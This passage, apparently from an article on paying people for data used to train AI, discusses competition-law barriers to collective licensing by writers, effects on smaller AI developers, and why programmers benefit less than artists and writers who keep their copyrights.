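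Competition law is a serious obstacle, because an agreement among independent writers on what to charge could count as price-fixing. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state which joint ventures are legal. They also argue that paying contributors would improve AI, since people supply better information when they have a stake in its use. That is plausible, but licence fees could also slow smaller AI developers and leave the largest companies, which can best afford them, with less competition.

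Most programmers would gain little from such a deal, since the code they write at work usually belongs to their employer. A company that licensed its code to an AI developer could keep all the money, unless a contract or law gave the staff who wrote it a share. Open-source programmers own much of their code, but they have already published it under licences that let others use it for free. Payment for data therefore suits software engineers much less than it suits writers, artists and photographers who keep their copyrights.
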